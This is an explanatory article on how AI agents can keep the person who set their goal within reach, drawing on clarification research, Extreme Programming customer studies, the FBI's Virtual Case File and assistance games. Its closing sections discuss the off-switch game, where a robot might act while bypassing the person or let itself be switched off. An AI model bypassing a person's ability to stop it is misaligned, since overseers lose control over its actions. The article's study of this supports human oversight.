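# Keeping the Person Who Set the Goal Within Reach While an AI Agent Works

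## What it means to keep the goal-setter within reach

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, files or an email account. A person gives it an instruction and may then leave it alone for minutes or hours. That person is the specifier, who sets the goal and can clarify or change it. A contact channel is anything that lets the agent ask the specifier a question, or lets the specifier correct or stop the agent, while the task is running. Examples include a chat window, an email address and a stop button.

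*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent producing a quarterly report. The agent spends thirty actions building a table by calendar quarters before it turns out that the user meant fiscal quarters, which divide the company's accounting year and may not start in January. One question at the second action could have saved all that work.

### Three ways the instruction can fail

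In the example the user left something out. A task is underspecified when its instruction lacks something the agent needs, and a clarification is information that later fills the gap, whether or not the agent asked for it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts these gaps by what is missing. "Write the summary" leaves the goal unclear because it doesn't say for whom or at what length. "List top customers" lacks a constraint, such as whether to rank them by revenue or by count. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't identify the input, and "send the report to the team" assumes context, such as which team. Not every gap makes an agent fail. When Pu and colleagues removed details from complete instructions, agents failed every time on some of the resulting versions, but on others they inferred the missing detail and succeeded.

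The instruction can also become wrong after the work has begun. Suppose an hour in, the user's director asks for European sales only, so the user now wants a different report. The agent can't infer this from the original wording, so it will build the wrong report however carefully it reads its instructions. A revision is a change that the specifier makes to a request already under way.

The facts can also change while the user's goal stays the same. For example, the finance department might restate its second-quarter revenue while the agent is working from the earlier file. The user may not know about the change either. If the agent happens to reopen the file, it will be the first to find the discrepancy, and the useful message then goes from the agent to the user.

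An agent that carries on as before after the user's wishes or the facts change is pursuing a stale goal. Good questions at the start would have prevented the omission about quarters, but they would not have helped with the director or the restated revenue, because at nine o'clock there was nothing to ask about yet.

### Asking, revising and stopping

A contact channel lets the agent ask questions and lets the person who set the goal revise it or stop the work. To ask, the agent must first notice that it lacks something. To revise the goal, the person must be able to reach the agent while it is working, and the agent must drop the old request as well as read the new one. Stopping requires the least understanding and the most reliability, because the order must take effect before the agent's next irreversible action.

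These ideas predate language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz of Microsoft Research asked designers to give users an efficient way to terminate an automated service, because a system uncertain of its user's aims will sometimes act when it should not. Revisions are a small but regular part of current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled half a million interruptions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people made 5% of them to change the requirements.

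Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues argue in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that a user who sends an agent a message must also be able to check that the agent understood it as they meant it. If the agent misreads a stated preference, the user is no better off for having stated it. The check matters most before an action that can't be undone.

An agent does not always have to stop working while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, imagine two coding agents working for the same person. One is writing a program to report daily sales and needs to know whose time zone determines when the day starts and ends. The other is programming a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped to wait for the person's answer, though neither had to. The first agent could write everything that does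 not depend on the time zone, search older reports for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds it. The agent with the quarterly report could likewise collect the sales records and draft the text while it waits for the user to answer its question about fiscal quarters.

### The specifier and the stand-ins

Someone or something other than the goal-setter could often answer the agent's question. A manager knows how the company defines its fiscal quarters, a written specification may state it, and last year's report would show it. Wang and colleagues separate gaps that existing records can fill from gaps that only the person who delegated the task can fill. When records can fill the gap, checking them is better than asking the goal-setter because it interrupts nobody. The fiscal-quarter question may well be one of these cases.

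No one else can reliably say what the person who set the goal wants from this task. A manager can report what the company usually does, but this person may want something different. A specification records what its writer thought when writing it, so it leaves out any later change of mind. Another language model can produce a plausible answer, but the agent could already do that itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that a request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget and the tolerance for layovers. A more capable model does not know these either.

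*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when an agent should ask the user a question. Before asking anything, REVOIR has a language model list what the user might have meant and simulate the user's reply under each reading. The simulated replies are used to estimate how much a real reply would be worth, but they cannot replace it because they come from guesses the agent already has.

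The specifier also has the authority to change the goal, whereas a stand-in who changes it has set a new one. A manager who outranks the user may have every right to do that, but the manager then becomes the specifier. The original specifier isn't always the best source of facts, though. For example, the finance department is a better source on whether the revenue figures are still correct.

### The case for leaving the specifier alone

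But people delegate to free their attention for something else, so a user who must sit by and answer questions has gained little from the agent. Pu and colleagues note that a question interrupts whatever the person was doing and delays the work until they reply, and that too many questions erode their trust. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts any discretionary request after the first instruction as an interruption, including requests for confirmation, and adds a penalty for questions that are hard to deal with or unlikely to help. A clear question may therefore be penalized less than a muddled one, a difference that a simple count of questions would miss.

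Delays grow when one person runs several agents, because a question that seems to cause little delay in one task can hold up another. In Wang and colleagues' model, the person answers one question at a time. If they are available in half of all periods and two agents are both stopped until they get an answer, the agent whose question comes second waits two periods longer on average.

### The ask-or-guess rule

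One comparison accounts for both sides of the dispute. The agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess (*p*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*) exceeds the burden of asking (*c*), or *p* × *L* > *c*.

The rule is a simple case of the value of information, a decision-theory measure of how much knowing a fact before acting improves the expected result. Dong and colleagues compute a question's value by averaging the expected result of acting after the reply over the possible replies, then subtracting the expected result of acting now. If the reply settles the matter completely, acting after it loses nothing, while acting now loses *p* × *L* on average, so the question is worth *p* × *L*. The agent asks the question if that is more than what is lost by asking. A vague or mistaken reply would be worth less.

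Suppose the agent preparing the quarterly report estimates a 30% chance that the user wants fiscal quarters, so without asking it would use calendar quarters. A wrong report would cost the user $200 in repairs and lost time, while answering a question would take $10 worth of attention. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.3 × $200 = $60, so the agent should ask. With these figures, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above 10/200, or 5%. If last year's report made the agent 97% sure of calendar quarters, the expected cost of guessing would be only $6, and it should proceed without asking. But if the report goes to investors and an error would cost $2,000, the remaining 3% chance of error has an expected cost of $60, and the agent should ask.

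So a fixed confidence threshold is a poor way to decide when to ask a question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) makes the same point about people, arguing that uncertainty should prompt a question mostly when a mistake would have serious consequences. Dong and colleagues tested the idea on language models with a guessing game that mixed animals, worth one point each, with medical diagnoses, worth ten. With a small penalty for each question, the agent that computed the value of information scored 14.14, while the best agent with a tuned confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the penalty in advance, whereas a working agent has to estimate how much a question would burden a person whose day it mostly cannot see.

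Horvitz had worked out a version with three options instead of two. LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings, estimated the probability that the user wanted this done. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar and filled in the appointment if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds depended on how good or bad each outcome would be. An unwanted action was worse when the user was deep in other work, so the program then required a higher probability before it acted.

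### When the reply takes six hours

So far the user has replied at once. Suppose instead that they are on a plane and take six hours to reply. The report takes the agent six hours, including one hour for the table that depends on the quarters, and each hour of lateness costs $15. If the agent guesses the quarters wrong but finds out before delivery, rebuilding the table takes another hour and $5 of computing. The chance of a wrong guess is still 30%.

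| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Guesses and never asks | 0.3 × $200 = $60 |
| Asks and halts until the reply | $10 + 6 × $15 = $100 |
| Asks, does the five hours of other work, then waits one hour | $10 + $15 = $25 |
| Asks, finishes everything on its guess, rebuilds the table if wrong | $10 + 0.3 × $20 = $16 |

Halting the work to ask a question has gone from the best choice to the worst. The agent always guesses the likelier of the two readings, so its chance of error never exceeds 50%. With a wrong guess costing $200, the expected cost of guessing is at most $100, which is what halting costs, so no degree of doubt between the readings could justify halting. Asking the same question while the work continues is still well worth it.

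The last row applies only while the report stays in a draft folder. If finishing the task means emailing the report to investors, sending it is an irreversible action, meaning nobody can undo its effect or make up for it. If an error costs $2,000, guessing costs $600 on average, and even six idle hours cost much less. The agent should do the other work and hold the email.

Asking questions is less useful when mistakes are easy to correct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a question-answering test in which a language model playing the user could correct wrong answers. By REVOIR's assessment, asking a question was often no better than answering at once and taking the correction. In a household-planning test, REVOIR's advantage came from choosing which questions to ask. It satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specially to ask for clarification,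 which satisfied 44%.

Wang and colleagues found that when replies are slow, it can be right for an agent to ask sooner if it has other work to do. In their example, the person is available half of the time and a single search of the records has a 50% chance of finding the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one unit of other work left should ask immediately, because the reply can arrive while it works. Asking immediately raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still the better policy overall. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles its user's attention well. The model assumes that every answer is correct, and it doesn't account for answers losing value as the agent builds further on its guess.

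### How long agents now work alone

Whether six hours of silence is realistic depends on how long people leave agents to work alone, and the available figures measure different things. Anthropic timed single stretches of work by Claude Code, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

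By June the totals at OpenAI were much larger. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. The median OpenAI employee had it running for 2.5 hours in a day, and employees at the 99th percentile for about 71 hours, counting agents working in parallel. Use outside the company was far lighter, but the tasks grew there too. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of the year.

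Those eight hours describe the size of the job, and the agent may finish it much faster. The best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also describes task size. It is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an agent is expected to complete half of the time. METR, which evaluates AI models, warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also designs the tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so a long horizon is little evidence of how an agent handles an incomplete request. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November OpenAI put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete without human help at 46%.

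According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, OpenAI was testing a mode in August that keeps Codex working until the user puts it "to sleep" and lets it create its own follow-up tasks from what it knows about the user. Such an agent has no natural finishing point at which the user reviews the result, and its original instruction gets older with every task it adds.

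## Software projects with a customer at hand

Programmers were building the wrong thing from incomplete requests long before anyone delegated work to a language model. In the 1990s, a team at the carmaker Chrysler tried to solve this problem partly by seating the customer, who is the specifier here, in the same room as the programmers. This is one of the twelve practices of the team's method, Extreme Programming (XP).

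Under the rule Fowler (2004) describes in *Onsite Customer*, the customer comes from the business side of the organization, will benefit from the system, and decides how much each possible feature is worth. Customers may keep their regular job but must be physically present, and the role is usually shared by several people. Kent Beck, who led the Chrysler team, sets a stricter rule in his article *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming*, which has the customer sit with the team full-time. According to a passage from Beck's book on the C2 wiki's *Onsite Customer* page, the customer is there to answer questions, resolve disputes and set small priorities.

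The older way was to write down the requirements first and build from that document, which works if someone can get it right. Fred Brooks wrote in 1987 that deciding precisely what to build is the hardest part of building software, and Lohan, Conboy and Lang (2011) still found the remark apt in *Examining Customer Focus in IT Project Management*. XP drops most of the document. The customer writes each feature on an index card as a "user story", a few sentences in ordinary language, and supplies a test that the finished feature must pass. Layman, Williams and colleagues explain in *Conjectures of Informal Communication-Centric Practices Observed in a Distributed Software Development Team* that the card usually doesn't contain enough to program from, so the developers have to keep asking. The seating rule follows from this, because a team without a full specification needs somebody nearby who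 can supply the missing parts.

### The Chrysler payroll project

Chrysler wanted to replace its many old payroll systems with one, called Chrysler Comprehensive Compensation, or C3. Fowler, who consulted on the project, recounts its history in *C3* (2004). Serious programming began in 1995 but never reached a stable state, and the project restarted under Beck in 1996. The new system went live in 1997 and paid about ten thousand people.

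The team described its routine the next year in an article in Distributed Computing. Customers wrote stories that would each take one to three weeks of uninterrupted work to implement. They also set the tests the system had to pass before release, with more tests for more important features. The developers could also talk directly to the people who ran the payroll. Kelly had earlier written that a business analyst relayed the requirements at C3, but withdrew the claim in *Correction* after Chet Hendrickson of the original team read it. The developers had worked out the requirements directly with the payroll staff, including what would count as acceptable.

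The project's later history is less clear. C3 acquired a second customer, and Chrysler cancelled the project after about four years. Practitioners argued for years about whether the company had ever meant to extend the system beyond the first nine or ten thousand employees. A contributor to the C2 wiki's *Was Chrysler Comprehensive Compensation Success* page reports that the second customer supposedly said, after the cancellation, that they had never thought the plan was really to launch the later groups. The contributor doesn't believe it, because nobody pays for a third of a payroll system.

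This is second-hand testimony from a quarrel, so it is weak evidence. If it's true, the developers had access to a customer who could have told them in one sentence that the next release wasn't wanted. Questions about how to calculate overtime would never have revealed that. The first customer's goal lapsed when the second took over, and the developers didn't learn of the change because nobody thought to ask the new customer about the goal itself.

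### How much of the customer a team uses

The obvious objection to the rule is that it ties up a competent employee for months. Koskela and Abrahamsson (2004), in *On-Site Customer in an XP Project*, measured the demand on the customer in a controlled case study. The customer was present for close to 100% of the development time, but the team needed only 21% of the customer's work effort, or about an hour and forty minutes of an eight-hour day.

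So the customer mostly needs to be available, and can do other work in the meantime, as Fowler's version of the rule allows. Koskela and Abrahamsson also found the role demanding, because the customer had to resolve issues quickly. An hour and forty minutes in unpredictable pieces is presumably more disruptive than the same time in one block. The figure also comes from only one project, and a team in a less familiar line of business might well have needed twice as much time.

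For *Quantitative Survey on Extreme Programming Projects*, Rumpe and Schröder collected 45 questionnaires from XP projects in the summer of 2001 and asked how fully each team used each practice, on a scale from 0 to 9. The on-site customer averaged 4.09, the second lowest of the twelve practices, while shared ownership of the code averaged 8.01. When asked about the main risks to their project, 28.9% of respondents named problems with the on-site customer, compared with 15.6% each for opposition to XP and technical trouble. One respondent called the lack of a customer "very dangerous". Another, who also had no customer on site, wasn't very worried, because the requirements were clear and the team held regular meetings.

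The survey doesn't establish that an absent customer makes projects fail. All but one of the respondents rated their project's success at 7 or higher out of 9, and many of those successful projects must have had a customer who was rarely there, because the average team used the practice so little. Rumpe and Schröder had no access to the customers, and they warn that people from failed XP projects may not have replied. The 28.9% is best read as a measure of what XP's supporters worried about.

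A cleaner comparison comes from an experiment in which thirteen teams worked in parallel on an extended version of an educational programming game. Six teams had a customer on site, while the other seven could reach theirs only by telephone or email. Having the customer on site substantially improved communication and sped up the work. Every team could reach its customer, so the result shows the advantage of a fast contact channel over a slower one. The game project also didn't involve taking a customer away from a regular job, which accounts for most of the expense of having one on site.

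Studies of agile methods in general, which include XP, mostly point the same way, but their evidence is thin. The thesis *Measuring customer contribution to the agile software development process* (2010) ranks active customer participation among the top three factors in a project's success. In *The Role of Onsite Customers in Agile Software Development*, Abouelelam and Benedicenti cite a comparison of four projects. Fixing defects took 6% of the effort where the customer was most involved and about 40% where involvement was low. The gap is large, but with only four projects, almost any other difference between them could explain it.

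A customer can also be close at hand without knowing what the developers need to learn. In *Usability assessment of an extreme programming project*, Jokela and Abrahamsson studied a controlled XP project and found that the method involved almost no attention to usability. Close cooperation with the customer had not made up for that. The person who orders a program often isn't the one who will use it all day, and may know no better than the developers where users will get stuck.

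### A customer six time zones away

Tekelec, an American telecommunications company, hired Radiante, a firm with programmers in the Czech Republic, to write a simulator of one of its signaling systems. Layman and colleagues reconstructed the project from interviews, emails and the records of its planning software. The team used Extreme Programming (XP), which relies on conversation, although the two offices shared only two working hours a day.

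The first month went badly. Tekelec's managers supplied broad goals, but nobody was definitely the customer. One early story required the simulator to recognize every command in the system's handbook. The people filling the customer's role wrote no tests and ignored the early versions. Then someone from the customer service department joined the project and needed the simulator by a fixed date to teach a class. The stories became specific. One called for the program to report a certain failure every 30 seconds. Everyone the researchers interviewed agreed that the project improved drastically.

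At about the same time the team started a mailing list. The Czech developers collected questions during their day, the Americans answered them when they got to work, and the replies were waiting the next morning. Requests for clarification were the most common kind of message. The customer also used the list to add or change stories in the middle of an iteration, XP's term for a short cycle of work, which here lasted two weeks. When the customer was traveling, two colleagues stood in and looked up the answers in the course materials. Radiante's development manager, who had spent five years at Tekelec and worked in its office, helped the two sides understand each other and sometimes translated for them.

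The team delivered 65 stories in just under six months. The customer was very satisfied with the communication, satisfied with the reliability, and neutral about the features, some of which the team had cut to meet the deadline.

The new customer, the deadline and the mailing list all arrived within a few weeks of one another, so we can't tell from this case which of them rescued the project. Layman and colleagues offer only conjectures, and they note that XP was new to everyone involved, which may account for some of the early confusion. But the first month suggests that contact alone isn't enough, because the developers could reach several people at Tekelec and none of them wanted the simulator for anything in particular. The later months show that an overnight reply can be fast enough when the developers save up their questions and have other work to do while they wait.

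### Overworked customers and stand-ins

The best-documented objection to the on-site customer is the strain on the customer. The thesis *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects* examines what it is like to be the customer on an Extreme Programming (XP) project. Teams agreed that having a customer on site was a drastic improvement on working from documents. But the customers were constantly under pressure and worked long hours, and the thesis describes the arrangement as apparently unsustainable and a great risk to XP projects.

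This seems to conflict with the case of the customer whom the developers needed only 21% of the time. The most likely explanation is that talking to developers is only the visible part of the job. The customers in the thesis also had to deal with the project's funders, clients and eventual users, and keep the trust of the rest of the business. A customer may need an afternoon of phone calls to find an answer that takes two minutes to give. The burden of a question, *c* in the ask-or-guess rule, should include the time spent finding the answer.

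The same thesis found that "the customer" was always a team rather than one person, and that the role covered ten different jobs, including testing the product and acting as "Political Advisor". The remedies included having customers work in pairs and having programmers go to sit with the customer instead of the other way around.

In *The Myth of the On-Site Customer*, a chapter published by O'Reilly, the requirements specialist Karl Wiegers calls the reasoning behind XP's rule sound, because developers who don't get timely answers have to wait or guess. But he says the customer representatives must be "knowledgeable and empowered". That condition is hard to meet because the people who know the business and can commit it to a decision tend to be busy, and someone a company can easily spare to sit with the programmers all day may be the person it needs least. One of Rumpe and Schröder's respondents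 complained of customers who were too busy or not competent enough to write the stories.

Many teams used stand-ins for the customer. In that survey, project managers, salespeople and even programmers sometimes filled the role. Lohan and colleagues studied seven agile teams at two sites, in Ireland and Norway, and concluded that communication problems with such stand-ins may impair a team's understanding of what the customer needs. Tekelec's stand-ins did well, but they were looking up facts about a goal that someone else had already settled, and they had the course materials to consult and a real customer who would be back in a few days. A programmer who stands in for the customer has neither advantage and can only guess at the answers to other developers' questions.

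### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2000 the FBI still ran its investigations largely on paper. Its supporting database was obsolete, and an agent had to go through twelve screens to upload one document. Congress provided $379.8 million for a three-year modernization called Trilogy. In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC for the software part, which then mostly meant giving the old programs a web interface. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined how Trilogy turned out in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005).

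The first big change was a good one. After September 11, 2001, the FBI reviewed the plan and saw that making the old database easier to use wouldn't let investigators find and share information across cases. It told SAIC to stop and build a new system, the Virtual Case File. From January to June 2002, FBI agents and SAIC engineers met in two-week sessions to work out what it should do. Goldstein (2005), who interviewed many of the participants for *IEEE Spectrum*, describes agents arriving with their own designs for the screens. By November the two sides had agreed on more than 800 pages of requirements, which specified the wording of some buttons but left larger matters vague.

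SAIC wrote the program in pieces and showed each piece to the FBI's team, some of whom worked in SAIC's building. Rick Reynolds, an SAIC vice president, said the FBI agents' usual reaction to seeing the finished code was "That isn't what I meant." The programmers tried to make the changes the agents suggested, and disputed changes went to a board with members from both sides. By SAIC's count, the agents made roughly 400 change requests from December 2002 to December 2003, or nearly eight a week.

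Some requests were only to move a button. Others took much more work because SAIC, in a hurry, had split the project among eight teams. When about a quarter of the system was complete, the FBI asked for a trail of links on every screen to show users how they had got there. One team designed it, but the others had to add it to screens they had already finished, and the schedule slipped. According to Route Fifty (2005), another SAIC executive complained to a Senate subcommittee that agents would look at the product, reject it and demand more changes by trial and error. The agents also had complaints, because they sometimes had two days to review a batch of code, worked through the night to do it, and then found that the next version didn't reflect their comments.

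It was also unclear who spoke for the FBI. The Inspector General counted 15 key technology managers on Trilogy since November 2001, five of them permanent or acting chief information officers. Investigators for the House Appropriations Committee were told that some requirements changed whenever senior managers did (*Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File*, 2005). FBI officials were also agreeing to changes with SAIC without telling the contracting officer, the only person who could make them binding. This caused damage at the end of 2003. FBI officials had told SAIC that they wouldn't hold certain missing items against the December delivery, so SAIC assumed the delivery was an evaluation copy. The government office that managed the contract insisted that a finished product was due. The contract had no acceptance criteria to settle the matter, and FBI officials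 had declined to write any.

SAIC delivered the software in December 2003, and the FBI rejected it, listing 17 deficiencies. SAIC replied that some of these were new requests. In March 2004 the FBI ran invented cases through the system from opening to closure and found about 400 more problems. It didn't report them to SAIC because it didn't want SAIC to think they were the only ones left. SAIC asked for about $56 million more to finish, which the FBI considered unacceptable. An outside reviewer recommended starting again with commercial software, and the FBI ended the project on March 8, 2005.

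By then the budget for the software part of Trilogy had risen from $119.2 million to $170 million. The House investigators list $105 million for the Virtual Case File itself, $40 million for equipment, $16.7 million for a later pilot and $1.2 million for the abandoned web interface, with $7.1 million unspent. The FBI estimated that it had spent about $50 million on services and hardware it could use again.

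### Did the contact fail?

Much of the evidence fits the view that contact between a customer and its developers fails when nobody has settled how to decide on changes. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI freeze the critical requirements before it signed another contract, which came close to the less careful conclusion that the FBI had talked to its developers too much.

Tekelec's customer also kept changing things. The team tracked how much work it finished in each two-week cycle, and the customer could schedule only about that much for the next one. Because the date and budget were fixed, adding a feature meant leaving another out. The FBI, by contrast, had agreed to reimburse SAIC's costs and pay a fee on top, so nobody had to drop an old request to add a new one. Zalmai Azmi, who became the FBI's chief information officer near the end of the project, told Goldstein, "There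 was no discipline to say enough is enough." The comparison is limited by the difference in scale, since Tekelec's simulator took less than eight person-months of work, while SAIC had around 200 programmers.

But the FBI did have an agreed procedure for changes, with a board that included both sides. The procedure wasn't worth much because the board ruled only on disputed changes, the requirements it had to apply were vague, and officials could go around the contract by talking to SAIC directly.

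Much of the failure had nothing to do with changes, and better rules about changes would not have prevented it. An arbitrator sorted the disputed deficiencies into new requests and SAIC's own errors, and about two-thirds were errors. (Goldstein gives 19 changes among 59 items, and the House investigators give 20 among 65.) Outside engineers also found 37 basic design flaws. For example, a server and its backup stood one above the other, so a single spilled can of soda could have destroyed both.

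The closest thing to a test began in June 2004, when the FBI had SAIC turn the most finished part of the system, which routed forms to supervisors for approval, into a pilot. This time the two sides fixed the requirements in July, defined what would count as acceptable, and set checkpoints that SAIC had to pass before continuing. Contact remained frequent, with Azmi meeting the project manager every morning at 8:15 and receiving a report every night. SAIC delivered the software by the end of December 2004, and the FBI began the pilot on schedule in January.

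So the same agency and the same contractor could talk daily and deliver on time once they had agreed on how to decide. This isn't a clean test, since the pilot was much smaller and had new managers and a fixed price. The pilot also made most users no more productive. Agents filled in a form on screen but still had to print, route and file it, because the FBI's records were on paper. The FBI's project manager said that productivity had never been the goal. Still, the pilot met its requirements without being much use, and freezing requirements doesn't prevent that. If the FBI had frozen its requirements in the summer of 2001, it would have received a web interface for a database it had already outgrown.

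Matthew Patton, a security engineer at SAIC, tried to raise a concern with the customer. He thought the design was flawed and that the FBI lacked the expertise to notice. His supervisor wasn't interested, so in October 2002 he posted a message to a security mailing list asking for help in reaching knowledgeable people at the FBI. The FBI's manager for Trilogy reported Patton to the bureau's security division, and later called the post untrue and sensitive. Patton denied revealing anything sensitive. The FBI then refused him a clearance, which ended his work on the project. Whoever was right about the post, the programmers had no accepted way to send warnings to the FBI, even though it was about to send them hundreds of requests.

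In the Virtual Case File project, contact gave the FBI a steady supply of clarifications and revisions but could not settle which of them to carry out. This indecision was a serious cause of the project's failure, though not the only one. The case gives no reason to think that less contact would have produced a better system.

### From developers to AI agents

A typical instruction to an AI agent is more like an XP index card than 800 pages of requirements. It's short and leaves things out, so it works best if someone is available to fill in the gaps. Koskela and Abrahamsson's 21% figure suggests that this person only needs to be reachable, not watching constantly, though how disruptive interruptions are for someone using an agent is a separate question. XP's tests should transfer well too. If a user can state in advance what the result must satisfy, the agent can check its work without interrupting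 them.

The question of who decides is almost the same for an AI agent. Suppose a company puts an agent in a shared chat channel where five colleagues can all write to it. One asks for the report by region, another asks for it by product, and a third, who has just taken over from the person who ordered it, says nothing. The agent is then in roughly SAIC's position. More messages won't help it unless it knows whose instruction counts and which version of the request is current. A sensible precaution would be to name the person who decides at the start, keep the current request written down in one place, and have any successor confirm it, which would have taken one conversation on C3.

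Some of SAIC's troubles should not recur with an AI agent. SAIC and the FBI fought over whether the FBI was reporting an error or making a new request, because the answer affected who was at fault and who paid. An agent has no fee to protect, so a user can usually just ask for a change.

An agent's speed changes the comparison more. Tekelec's Czech developers waited overnight for answers in a project that lasted nearly six months, so each wait was less than 1% of the whole. If an agent could do a job in an hour, a twelve-hour wait would be twelve times as long as the work. A channel that suited the developers would be useless to that agent unless it had other work or could go ahead on a guess.

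An AI agent can often guess, because redoing the work may take it little effort. A change that forced eight teams of programmers to refit their screens might take an agent a short while and some computing. This lowers *L*, the loss from a wrong guess in the ask-or-guess rule, so fewer questions are worth asking beforehand. It also makes showing a draft more attractive than asking a question. The FBI's agents spent six months describing what they wanted and found out what they had meant only when they saw the code, whereas an AI agent could have shown them a draft on the first afternoon.

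This approach has two limits. Redoing the work can't undo an irreversible action, and people don't check results any faster when the agent speeds up. The FBI's reviewers were already working through the night to keep up with human programmers. For the quarterly report, an agent can build the table both ways and let the user pick, which takes a minute. If the two versions differed in hundreds of places and each took a day to review, it would be better to ask first.

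## A robot that can wait to ask

The mathematical case for staying in contact during a task comes mostly from research on robots that help people, so here the agent is a robot and the specifier is the person it helps. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared two designs. In one, the robot first learns what the person wants and then acts alone on what it has learned. In the other, the robot treats the person as part of its environment and can keep learning about the goal until the task is done.

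### A pie for Alice

Shah explained the difference on a podcast hosted by Chauhan. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot has no good way to guess whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three.

Suppose it is four o'clock and Alice gets home at five. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another. The robot that must learn the goal before it acts can start on a guess and finish at six, with a two-in-three chance of making the wrong pie if all three pies are equally likely. Or it can wait for Alice and serve the right pie at seven. The other robot makes the crust, asks Alice about the filling when she gets home, and serves the right pie at six.

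To find that plan, the second robot works out what each possible pie requires and finds that every pie begins with a crust. It also predicts that Alice will be home and able to answer by the time the steps start to differ. So its plan at four o'clock includes a question it can't ask her yet and a different next step for each answer.

The first design can't produce this plan because it splits the work between two modules. One estimates the goal, and the other plans as if that estimate will never improve. Shah and colleagues also considered alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, but concluded that this doesn't work either. The planning module still plans as if no answer will come, so it has no reason to stop at an empty crust.

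Shah described two more advantages of the combined design. A robot whose only job is to learn Alice's preferences might ask what color she would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed from Mars. A robot that also plans can wait to ask such questions until the answers might affect what it is about to do. It can also learn by watching Alice, so if she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl at once.

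The pie is an easy case because the crust suits every filling. If Alice might have wanted soup, an hour of work on the crust might have been wasted. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a general version of the problem, in which the person reveals the goal at a random moment and the robot can't learn anything about it before then. Until that moment, the robot does best by taking actions that leave it well placed to pursue whichever goal the person reveals.

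### The assistance game

The second design addresses a problem that researchers call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same score, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The robot has to infer the goal from what the person does, which can include answering questions.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define the game with these parts:

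- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as "crust made, no filling".
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible goals. The actual goal, θ, is one of them.
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) is the reward both players get for a pair of actions in state *s* when the goal is θ.
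- *P*₀ gives the starting probabilities of the states and goals.
- γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The players choose their strategies to maximize the expected sum of γᵗ*R* over all time steps *t*. The robot's belief *b*(θ) is the probability it gives to each goal θ. After each human action, the robot multiplies *b*(θ) by the probability that a person with goal θ would take that action, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

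In the kitchen, Θ is {apple, blueberry, cherry}, and each starts with a probability of one-third. Making the crust is equally useful for all three. When Alice says "cherry", *b*(cherry) goes to 1. Goals can be far more complicated. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a programming task where θ is a set of tests the program must pass, which is close to what the customer supplied in Extreme Programming.

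Computing the best strategy is usually intractable because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. The few earlier projects that *AssistanceZero* lists had around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the theory, told Filan (2021) that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. The theory describes how a good assistant would behave, but not how to train a system to behave that way.

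### The off-switch game

Alice may also need to stop the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have an incentive to let her. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

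Suppose an agent is deciding whether to send a finished report to the sales department tonight. It thinks there is a 60% chance that sending it would be worth $100 to the user and a 40% chance that it would do $80 of damage. The user knows which of these is true.

| What the agent does | If sending is worth $100 (60%) | If sending does $80 of damage (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the report | $100 | −$80 | $28 |
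| Switches itself off | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proposes sending it and waits | $100 | $0 | $60 |

Waiting is worth $32 more than sending, which is exactly the damage the user is expected to prevent (0.4 × $80).

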